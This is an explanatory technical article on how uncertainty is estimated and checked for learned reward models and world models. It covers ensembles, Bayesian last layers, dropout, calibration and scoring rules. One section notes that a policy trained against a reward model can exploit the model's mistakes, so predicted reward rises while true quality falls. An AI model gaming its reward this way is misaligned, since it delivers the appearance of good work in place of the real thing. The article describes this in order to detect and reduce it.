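# Reliability of the uncertainty estimates of learned reward models and world models

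## What do reward models and world models predict, and what does their uncertainty mean?

A reward model is a neural network that learns, from human or other judgements, to score how good an output or an action is. Chatbot developers use reward models in place of human graders, because training requires far more judgements than people can supply. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what happens next, given the present situation and usually an action. Robotics researchers use world models to check the consequences of a movement before the robot makes it. Because both kinds of model are sometimes wrong, many methods also compute an uncertainty estimate, a number that should be large where the prediction is likely to be bad, and use it to make decisions.

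Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built such a method for training language models. A fast reward model compares two answers to the same prompt. If its uncertainty is below a threshold, the method uses the fast model's choice. Otherwise, it sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but much slower model that reasons at length before it decides. On RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 answer pairs, the fast model alone picked the better answer 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 89.2%. When the researchers chose pairs at random, they had to send 42.5% of them to reach 89.1%, so the uncertainty estimate helped identify the pairs the fast model got wrong.

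*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter placed between a human operator and a robot arm playing Jenga. The filter runs each proposed movement through a world model and overrides the operator if the movement leads towards a collapse, or towards situations where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The training data held 720 attempts, only 90 of them failures, and a tower can fall in many more ways than that. A world model may predict a harmless outcome for an action it has no data about, and a filter that ignored uncertainty would then allow the action. In a simpler test, the training data never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden rectangle, and the model predicted that a car driving in would jump to a safe spot outside. In a simulated block-pulling task, 41% of attempts failed with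 no filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with the full filter.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Careful numerical ratings of single answers are scarce and expensive, so most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a score, $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the difference into a probability that the annotator prefers $y$:

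$$p = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1.1 gives 1/(1 + 0.333), or 0.75, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.90. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. At a difference of 1.1, the penalty is 0.29 if the annotator chose the more probable answer and 1.39 if the annotator chose the other.

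The 0.75 expresses uncertainty only about what the annotator will choose. The scores themselves may also be uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating this second uncertainty, puts an interval around each score and uses the formula to convert these intervals into a range of preference probabilities. If both scores in the example could be off by 0.5 in either direction, the difference lies between 0.1 and 2.1, and the preference probability between 0.52 and 0.89.

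Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves. Two reward models can give the same answer very different scores and still make identical predictions about which answers people will prefer. For this reason, Xu and colleagues had their model directly estimate the difference in score between two answers, and they estimated the uncertainty of that difference.

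### World models and rollouts

The term "world model" goes back to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions, according to Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field. In its simplest modern form a world model is a probability distribution over the next state, given the present state and the action:

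$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The state $s$ may be a list of joint angles and speeds, a compressed code that another network computes from camera images, or the video frames themselves. Some models also predict the reward. The output is a distribution because the same push on the same block can have different results. Models for robots commonly predict a bell curve for each quantity in the state, described by a mean and a spread.

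Planning usually requires predicting more than one step ahead. In a rollout, the model repeatedly uses its own prediction as the starting point for the next, for as many steps as the planner needs. This takes fewer resources than running a real robot. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-wheeled robot that learned to race mostly inside rollouts. After 11 minutes of real driving, it beat a conventional controller by a wide margin. But errors can grow over a rollout because each prediction builds on the last. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. After ten predicted steps through such a zone, the predicted car is five step-lengths behind the real one. To limit such errors, Frauenknecht and colleagues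 end a rollout once the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, either at a single step or in total over the rollout.

### Two ways to arrive at 0.5

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness or disagreement in the outcome itself, which more data does not remove. In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and gets one answer of 356 words and one of 53. Some annotators prefer the detail and others prefer the short reply. If people split evenly, the correct predicted probability that an annotator prefers the longer answer is 0.5, and it will still be 0.5 after another thousand votes. Using individual annotator votes from two large preference datasets, the paper found real disagreement in 39% and 24% of pairs, most of it due to taste or vague prompts rather than careless annotators.

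A reward model should also output 0.5 when it compares two legal arguments in a language that appears nowhere in its training data, because it has no grounds for preferring either. But people who read the language might agree almost unanimously on which is better, and a few dozen of their votes would move the prediction close to 0 or 1. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the model's lack of knowledge and that more of the right data would reduce it.

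A prediction of 0.5 is not enough to distinguish these cases. We also need the range of hypotheses behind it. Each hypothesis about people's preferences has a weight, which we update by Bayes' rule as votes come in. The updated probability distribution over hypotheses (or over a network's parameters) is called the posterior. For the legal arguments, suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first, that people choose the first answer 90% of the time or that they choose it 10% of the time. The prediction is then 0.5. A single vote for the first answer changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, and the prediction to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

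The arithmetic also gives a measure of each part. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, and it splits exactly into two terms:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between hypotheses} + \text{average variance within them}$$

For the necklaces, every plausible hypothesis predicts an even split, so all of the 0.25 variance is within hypotheses and therefore aleatoric. For the legal arguments, 0.16 of the variance is epistemic, because the hypotheses disagree, and the 0.09 within hypotheses is aleatoric. After the one vote, the epistemic part falls to about 0.06 and the aleatoric part stays at 0.09. Real networks have too many parameters for an exact posterior, so practitioners approximate it, for example with an ensemble of networks or a Bayesian treatment of the last layer.

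The distinction changes decisions. Xu and colleagues use only the epistemic part to decide which pairs go to a stronger judge, because a stronger judge cannot settle a matter of taste. Seo and colleagues tested their filter on the block-pulling task with a measure that mixes the two parts. The failure rate was about the same as with the epistemic measure (18% against 20%), but 28% of attempts ran out of time, against 8%. With the mixed measure, the filter repeatedly intervened where the outcome was merely noisy.

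Even the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can be unreliable. A reward model can in principle represent an even split by giving both answers the same score, but Zhang and colleagues found that the reward models of 2024 mostly did not. When most annotators had called a tie, one leading model still gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.76, not far below the 0.84 it gave when annotators agreed on a winner.

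The definition specifies "the right data" because additional data can leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two possible inputs. All the training examples are at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit that the model has never observed. The best prediction is 0.5 at both inputs. A single example from input 1 would reveal the bit, but a million more from input 0 would not help. If a small fraction *p* of the training data does come from the missing region, the dataset has to grow to about 1/*p* examples before it helps much, which is 100,000 examples if *p* is one in 100,000. Collecting more data is therefore a poor way to reduce epistemic uncertainty unless someone knows which inputs the data is missing from.

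The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information the model has. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss counts as aleatoric, but someone who measured the coin's exact motion could predict how it lands. Likewise, a reward model given the annotator's identity could predict much of the necklace vote.

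### Calibration, coverage, ranking and scale

People ask several different things of an uncertainty estimate, and an estimate can deliver one without the others.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) defines perfect calibration for a yes-or-no outcome as the true probability being equal to the forecast. If a calibrated reward model gives the first answer a 0.75 probability of being preferred in each of 1,000 pairs, annotators will prefer the first answer in about 750 of them. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so a single pair can't confirm or refute it. A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless, such as one that outputs 0.5 for every pair when the order of the two answers is random.

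For quantities such as positions, the counterpart is coverage, the share of true outcomes that fall inside the intervals or sets a model predicts. Cao and Bansal draw a ball around each predicted state of the robot, use the next camera image to check whether the outcome fell inside, and widen the ball after a miss. They target a long-run rate of misses. Because this rate is an average, a car that spends a tenth of its time in a slippery zone can have 90% coverage even if every prediction in the zone misses.

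The last distinction is between ranking, which means ordering cases by likely error, and scale, which means stating the size of that error correctly. Suppose a world model's position errors on four predictions are 1, 2, 4 and 8 cm, and its stated uncertainties are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 cm. The ranking is perfect, but the stated uncertainties are ten times too small. They are good enough for picking out the worst prediction for a human to check, but an arm kept only two stated uncertainties away from the tower could knock it over. Multiplying by ten corrects the scale here only because the factor is the same in all four cases.

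Uncertainty estimates can rank errors usefully but misstate their size. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tested networks that replace slow engineering simulations. With dropout, a common method, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was 0.56, but the errors were typically more than four times the stated size. Conversely, a model that attaches its average error to every prediction can pass standard calibration tests, as *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) notes, even though its estimates don't show which predictions to doubt. Ranking is mainly what matters when choosing which pairs to send to a better judge, whereas setting a safety margin requires estimates of the right size.

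### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

The usual way to check a model is to train it on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. That works if the model will later receive the same kinds of cases. Reward models and world models mostly will not, because a policy (the rule or model that chooses the actions or writes the outputs) uses them and changes which cases they receive. This difference between the cases in training or testing and the cases in use is called distribution shift. Here the shift is systematic, because a policy optimized for high predicted reward moves towards whatever the model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. Predicted reward can then keep rising while true quality falls.

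A reward model is trained on answers from an early policy, so the shift begins with the first steps of policy training, and each update makes the current policy's answers less like the early ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that even unlimited data from the early policy would not fix this. If the network cannot match human judgement everywhere, the best fit to the old answers is generally not the best fit to the new ones. *R-Align* (2026) compares two training runs of the same 8-billion-parameter language model, each supervised by a different reward model with similar benchmark accuracy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. *RewardBench 2* (2025), itself an accuracy benchmark, describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training.

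A reward model can stay calibrated when the policy it scores changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a reward model's probabilities stayed close to the truth as a small policy's answers changed. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The run was short and used problems with an answer key, so it is much weaker evidence of how often calibration will last on open-ended writing.

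World models have a similar problem. Their training data often comes from experts, who take sensible actions, but a planner must also evaluate bad ones. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on recordings of an agent pushing a block to a target. An agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it in these recordings, so a model can predict well while ignoring the action. When the researchers changed the task to avoiding the block, the models failed, even though the task only required new combinations of familiar positions and movements. Testing on held-out recordings of the original task would not have revealed this failure, because those recordings contain the same pattern. Prediction error may also be a poor guide to how useful a model is for planning. In the planning tests of *stable-worldmodel* (2026), it correlated poorly with whether a plan succeeded.

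An uncertainty estimate should help here by rising on unfamiliar cases, and sometimes it does rise. Xu and colleagues' estimate was higher on average for both of their outside benchmarks than for the dataset their reward model was trained on. But the Jenga filter's uncertainty score, which Cao and Bansal computed for their slippery car, stayed low throughout the zone where the car no longer moved as the model predicted.

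## How is an uncertainty estimate obtained from a neural network?

A trained network has one setting of its parameters and gives one prediction per input. Epistemic uncertainty arises because other settings would have fit the training data about as well. Computing the exact posterior over these settings is infeasible, so engineers generate a few alternative settings, or derive a formula to use in their place, and measure how much the predictions vary. Some methods instead train the network to output a spread directly, but that spread measures something other than epistemic uncertainty.

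### Training the network several times

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the most direct method, which is to train several networks and average their predictions. Each network starts from different random parameters and sees the training data in a different order. The spread between their predictions is called the ensemble disagreement. The paper recommended five networks, which is still a common choice. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), still calls these deep ensembles the gold standard, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

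For a reward model with $K$ members that give an answer the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the reward and its uncertainty are the mean and the standard deviation:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

Suppose five ensemble members score an answer 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. The mean is 1.1. The squared deviations from it add up to 0.10. Dividing by 4 gives 0.025, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, $u$ = 0.16. *RewardUQ* extends the interval 2 × $u$ to either side of the mean, here from 0.78 to 1.42. The multiplier 2 is a choice, and another method in the same comparison uses 0.5. The formula does not guarantee that the interval contains the true reward with any particular frequency.

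The spread of an ensemble's predictions can indicate ignorance because training moves all the members towards the same prediction where data are plentiful, while elsewhere they keep some of their initial differences. But the size of those differences depends on how the engineers initialised and trained the networks. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the epistemic uncertainty of a deep ensemble as disagreement induced by random initialisation, which is only part of the uncertainty that remains given the data. A second source of variation is the bootstrap, which gives each member its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the original. Each dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their networks worse.

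An ensemble of $K$ models takes $K$ times the training, memory and storage of one model. For large language models, most researchers avoid this by sharing the part that takes the most compute. In one of the ensembles in *RewardUQ*, a single frozen language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and 20 small networks ("heads") each compute a reward from it. The language model runs only once per answer. To keep the heads from becoming too alike, the training loss penalizes each head for moving away from its own random starting point. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a related scheme in which this kind of anchoring makes the ensemble approximate the posterior, provided that the starting points are drawn from a sensible prior.

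Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets the members differ throughout the network. Each member has its own adapter, a set of small corrections added to the frozen weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *RewardUQ* trains eight adapters. This saves training memory, but each member computes its own embedding, so the language model has to run eight times per answer. *RewardUQ* tests this ensemble only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, while it tests heads that share an embedding on models of up to 32 billion.

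### Why reward ensembles need centring

Human comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so each member of a reward ensemble can have its own offset for each prompt. Suppose five members score one answer 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and a second answer to the same prompt −1.0, −1.2, −0.9, −1.1 and −1.3. Their probabilities that an annotator prefers the first answer are close: 0.88, 0.92, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.93. Adding 0, 3, −2, 1 and −2 to both scores of the five members in turn leaves the differences unchanged, and therefore also the probabilities and the training loss. But the first answer's scores become 1.0, 4.2, −1.1, 2.1 and −0.7. Their mean is still 1.1, while their standard deviation rises from 0.16 to 2.16. A system that uses this standard deviation to decide which cases to send to a human would flag the answer unnecessarily.

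Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pointed out that these offsets also make the minimum or the median of an ensemble's scores meaningless. Their remedy adds a small penalty to the training loss for each pair of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

For the second member above, the scores after the shift are 4.2 and 1.8, so the square of their sum rises from 0 to 36. Training with the penalty therefore pushes the offset back towards zero without favouring either answer. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that practitioners often overlook it.

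Using the difference between the two scores, as Xu and colleagues did, also avoids the problem because the offsets cancel. In the example, the spread of the difference is 0.32 with or without the offsets. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers, such as toxicity scores, have no free offset and need no centring.

### A Bayesian last layer

The Bayesian calculation becomes feasible if we apply it only to the last layer and treat the rest of the network as fixed. Let $z$ be the embedding of a prompt and answer, and let the reward be a weighted sum of its entries, $r = \theta^\top z$. The weights $\theta$ start with a bell-curve prior centred on zero. Their posterior has no simple formula, so the Laplace approximation finds the most probable $\theta$ and replaces the posterior with a bell curve that has the same curvature at that point. A sharp peak means that even small changes to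 $\theta$ would fit the data much worse. A flat one means that the data barely constrain $\theta$. In *RewardUQ* the curvature and the resulting uncertainty are

$$H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} w\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected answer, $w$ is a weight for each pair, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior.

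As an example, suppose an embedding has two features, and $\lambda$ and every $w$ equal 1. In 99 comparisons, the two answers differed by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. The matrix $H$ is then diagonal, with entries 99 + 1 = 100 and 0 + 1 = 1. An answer with only the first feature, which the comparisons cover well, has $z = (1, 0)$ and $u = \sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$. An answer with only the rare second feature has $z = (0, 1)$ and $u = 1$. An answer with both has $u \approx 1.005$, so adding the well-covered feature does not reduce the uncertainty from the rare one.

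The method is cheap. It needs one matrix, works on a network that someone has already trained, and adds almost nothing to the cost of scoring an answer. But the size of $u$ depends on some choices that are easy to miss:

- The uncertainty of a feature that no comparison has touched is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so it comes entirely from the prior. *RewardUQ* searched over values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1, which would put it anywhere between 32 and 3.2.
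- The correct weight $w$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted preference probability, and it never exceeds 0.25. *RewardUQ* sets it to 1, following earlier work, so that $H$ can grow as new comparisons arrive without a fresh sum over all the old ones. With correct weights, the first entry of $H$ in the example would be at most 25.75, and $u$ would be at least 0.2 instead of 0.1.
- With $w$ fixed at 1, swapping the winner and the loser of a comparison leaves $H$ unchanged. A hundred votes that contradict the weighted-sum formula lower $u$ exactly as much as a hundred that fit it.

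Offsets are a problem here too, because a feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value in $z^+$ and $z^-$. It cancels out of $H$, so no amount of comparison data reduces the uncertainty along it. When comparing two answers, it is therefore safer to put the difference of their embeddings into the formula for $u$.

The larger assumption is that the embedding is right. As Gillis and Trappenberg note, a Bayesian last layer does not account for uncertainty about the features themselves. If the network gives a bizarre answer nearly the same embedding as an ordinary one, $u$ will be nearly the same for both. One response, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, constrains the network during training so that inputs that are far apart stay far apart in the embedding.

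### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step, so that the units do not become too dependent on one another. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on, ran the same input through the network $T$ times with different random subsets, and used the variation between the outputs $\hat y_t$ as uncertainty:

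$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(\hat y_t - \text{mean}\big)^2$$

The constant $1/\tau$ represents noise in the outcome and is the same for every input. This method is called Monte Carlo dropout. Many networks already contain dropout, so the only extra computation is the repeated runs. *RewardUQ* applies the method just before the final layer, with 20 random subsets, so most of the language model runs only once.

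Gal and Ghahramani proved that dropout training approximately fits the distribution over random subsets of the network's units to the posterior of a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process. They also trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested their predictions far beyond the data. Ordinary dropout and Monte Carlo dropout both predicted nonsensical values, but only Monte Carlo dropout showed that its prediction was unreliable, by giving a wide uncertainty band.

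The width of such a band depends heavily on the dropout rate. If one unit contributes 1.0 to a reward and dropout removes it 10% of the time, the reward's standard deviation is about 0.3. At a rate of 1%, it is about 0.1. Both rates are within the range that *RewardUQ* searched. In practice, training adapts the weights to the rate, which reduces this dependence somewhat. For a given rate and set of trained weights, the spread is the same whether a hundred comparisons or a million produced those weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, and that dropout with an untuned rate looks more like an ensemble whose members share parameters. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, these members stay near a single solution, whereas separately trained networks reach quite different ones, so dropout tends to understate epistemic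 uncertainty far from the training data.

### Heads that predict a spread

A network can also output its own uncertainty. Instead of one number, the last layer produces a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $y$ is the observed outcome. Suppose the prediction misses by 2. A stated $\sigma$ of 1 gives a loss of 2.0, a $\sigma$ of 4 gives 1.51, and a $\sigma$ of 2 gives 1.19, the lowest possible. The loss therefore penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution, and with enough data the network learns how far outcomes typically fall from its mean for each kind of input.

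The network learns aleatoric uncertainty this way, at least if the mean is accurate. The network has no training examples of what to output on inputs unlike the training data, so the variance it predicts there could be large or tiny. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, warned that the variance takes arbitrary values on such inputs, which can disrupt planning.

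Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built such a head for language-model rewards. Their model, URM, predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and then combines the attribute scores into one reward. They trained it on ratings of these attributes and tried two losses. The first is the multi-attribute version of the formula above. The second draws a random score from the predicted bell curve and penalises its squared distance from the rating $R$. Averaged over the random draw, this second loss equals $(\mu - R)^2 + \sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma = 0$ however noisy the ratings are, so any spread that remains after training is not an estimate of the noise. The second loss still gave the higher accuracy on RewardBench, 92.9% against 91.7%, so choosing the more accurate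 model meant choosing the one whose spread has the weaker justification.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three URMs with different random seeds and take the largest gap between the rewards they predict. They also use the largest variance that any of the three predicts, which is meant to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

Ratings help here because comparisons provide very little information about noise in a reward. If annotators prefer one of two answers 75% of the time, the scores may differ by 1.1 with no noise, or by about 1.8 with random variation of standard deviation 2 in that difference. The votes on that pair fit both explanations equally well. *RewardUQ* uses the simpler one, in which the sigmoid formula accounts for all the randomness in the votes and the reward itself is a fixed number. Any uncertainty about the reward is then epistemic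 by definition.

A bell curve is symmetric, but the distribution of real rewards may not be. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward head to output a series of quantiles, which are the values that the true reward falls below 10% of the time, 20% of the time, and so on. Each quantile has its own lopsided penalty, the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for an output that is too low by 1 and 0.1 for one that is too high by 1. The average penalty is therefore smallest when the output is the value that the reward exceeds one time in ten. The median serves as the reward, and the width of an interval between quantiles serves as the uncertainty. This takes one model and one training run, whereas Pan and colleagues consider ensembles too computationally demanding for training large language models. They treat a wide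 interval as a sign that the reward model's score for an answer is unreliable. This is only partly justified, because the pinball loss, like the bell-curve loss, does not train the network to widen the interval for answers unlike those in its training data.

### The probabilistic ensemble for dynamics

Since predicted variances capture noise and ensembles capture ignorance, it makes sense to use both. Chua and colleagues did so for world models in 2018, in a system called PETS. It has five networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample of a robot's experience, and each predicts a bell curve for the next state. The combined variance is the sum of two parts:

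$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose the members predict that a gripper will end up at 10.0, 10.2, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.3 cm, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 cm. The aleatoric variance is 0.09 cm² and the epistemic variance is 0.02 cm², so most of the uncertainty is noise. The total variance of 0.11 cm² corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.33 cm.

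PETS learned to control a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, with one eighth of the data that a leading method without a world model needed. In tests with parts of the design removed, single networks with a predicted variance generally did better than ensembles without one, and the full design did best on every task except the simplest. These results measure control performance and don't show whether a figure such as 0.02 is correct. The architecture is still in use, and the one-wheeled robot of Frauenknecht and colleagues learned to race inside a probabilistic ensemble. Their method treats the members' predictions as noisy observations of one true distribution, which assumes that the members are unbiased wherever their disagreement is low.

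That assumption matters because the epistemic term measures only the part of the error on which the members differ. Suppose each member's mean misses the truth by an error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. On average, the squared spread between members is $1 - \rho$ cm² (computed with $K-1$), and the squared error of their average is $\rho + (1-\rho)/K$ cm². Five independent members have a typical spread of 1 cm, and their average is off by about 0.45 cm, so the spread overstates the error. At a correlation of 0.9, the spread shrinks to 0.32 cm and the error of the average grows to 0.96 cm, three times the spread. Adding members does not fix this, since with a thousand of them the spread would still be 0.32 cm and the error 0.95 cm. Nor can $\rho$ be estimated from the predictions alone, because five members that agree because they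 are accurate look the same as five that share a mistake.

A shared error can also end up in the noise term. If none of the five networks is flexible enough to represent how a gripper slips, each will learn to predict extra variance to account for its errors, even though a better model could predict the slips.

Most ways of reducing the compute an ensemble needs make its members more correlated, because they cannot disagree about the parts they share. In BatchEnsemble, an early design of this kind, each member rescales one common set of weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that the members compute nearly the same thing. For language-model rewards, the main shared part is the pretrained network. To measure its influence, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times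 as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. But on answers from a policy trained against one of them, reward models from different pretraining runs agreed substantially less than those from the same run. An ensemble built on a single pretrained model, the only kind most teams can afford, leaves that extra disagreement out of its uncertainty estimate.

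## How are uncertainty estimates checked against outcomes?

None of these methods guarantees a correct uncertainty estimate, so researchers have to compare the estimates with outcomes. Every test pools many predictions because a single outcome cannot refute a probability, and every test misses some kind of bad estimate.

### Probabilities against frequencies

Suppose a reward model predicts 0.8 for the first answer in each of 100 pairs, and annotators prefer the first answer in 65 of them. The gap is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. Some gap would arise by chance, because even with a true probability of 0.8 the number of wins varies from one set of 100 pairs to the next. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

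$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

The gap is almost four standard errors. A calibrated model would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries, so the model is overconfident on these pairs.

A reliability diagram repeats the comparison over the whole range of predictions. It sorts them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots each bin's observed frequency against its average prediction. For a calibrated model, the points lie close to the diagonal. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) point out in the *Supplementary Information* to their work on tropical cyclones that the average prediction is not always the middle of the bin. Cyclones rarely strengthen suddenly, so within the 20–30% bin a forecast of 24% is more common than one of 28%.

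The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|f_m - \bar p_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average, and $f_m$ is the observed frequency. If the 100 pairs above make up a quarter of the test set, and $\bar p_m$ equals $f_m$ in every other bin, the ECE is 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.04.

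If a preference dataset always lists the preferred answer first, the first answer wins 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a flipped copy of each pair with the opposite label. The flipped copies are not new evidence, so a standard error should use the original number of pairs. *RewardUQ* also applies a similar formula to the ends of its intervals, as a "bound calibration error".

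Opposite errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives the first answer a 0.8 chance of winning in each of 50 pairs of computer programs and 50 pairs of poems. The first answer wins 48 of the program pairs and 32 of the poem pairs. That is 80 wins in 100, so the bin shows no gap between prediction and outcome, even though the model's prediction is 0.16 too low for programs and 0.16 too high for poems. Checking each group separately would reveal these errors, but only if evaluators think to separate those groups.

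Random variation raises the ECE even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the formula takes absolute values, so deviations in different bins can't cancel. Such a model has an ECE of about 0.10 on average with 100 predictions spread evenly over ten bins, and about 0.01 with 10,000. ECEs are therefore hard to compare unless the test sets have similar sizes and the same bins. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets more errors cancel within each bin.

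### Scores that honest probabilities minimise

A scoring rule avoids bins by penalising each prediction separately. The Brier score is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Training a reward model on comparisons minimises this same penalty.

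Suppose the true probability is $q$ and the model reports $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only at $p = q$, so reporting the true probability gives a lower expected penalty than any other report. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. In the example with 65 wins, if the true probability is 0.65, the expected penalty is 0.250 for a report of 0.8 and 0.2275 for a report of 0.65. The log score is also strictly proper, because its expected value, $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, has a slope of zero only at $p = q$, where it is lowest. In the same example, the expected log score is 0.708 for a report of 0.8 and 0.647 for a report of 0.65.

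Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the true probability is 0.65, the absolute error $|p-y|$ averages 0.455 for a model that reports 0.65, but only 0.35 for one that reports 1. A model trained on this penalty would learn to overstate its confidence. The second loss that Lou and colleagues tried for their reward model has a similar defect, because it is lowest at a stated spread of zero.

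A low score does not establish calibration, because proper scores also depend on how informative the predictions are. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 in half of the pairs and 0.1 in the other half. A model that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A model that outputs 0.99 for the first half and 0.01 for the second is overconfident but has a lower expected score of 0.098.

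The Brier score is also weak at judging forecasts of rare events. If an event has a probability of 1%, a forecast of 1% gets an average Brier score of 0.0099 and a forecast of zero gets 0.0100, a difference that would take a very large test set to detect. The log score has the opposite problem, because it gives the forecast of zero an infinite penalty the first time the event happens. In *WeatherNext 3*, a 2026 paper on Google's current global weather model, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues evaluate rain forecasts only up to 4 mm in six hours, because heavier rain is too sparse in the test data.

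For quantities such as positions or temperatures, the usual proper score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let $F(z)$ be the predicted probability that the quantity is at most $z$. If the outcome is $y$, the score is

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

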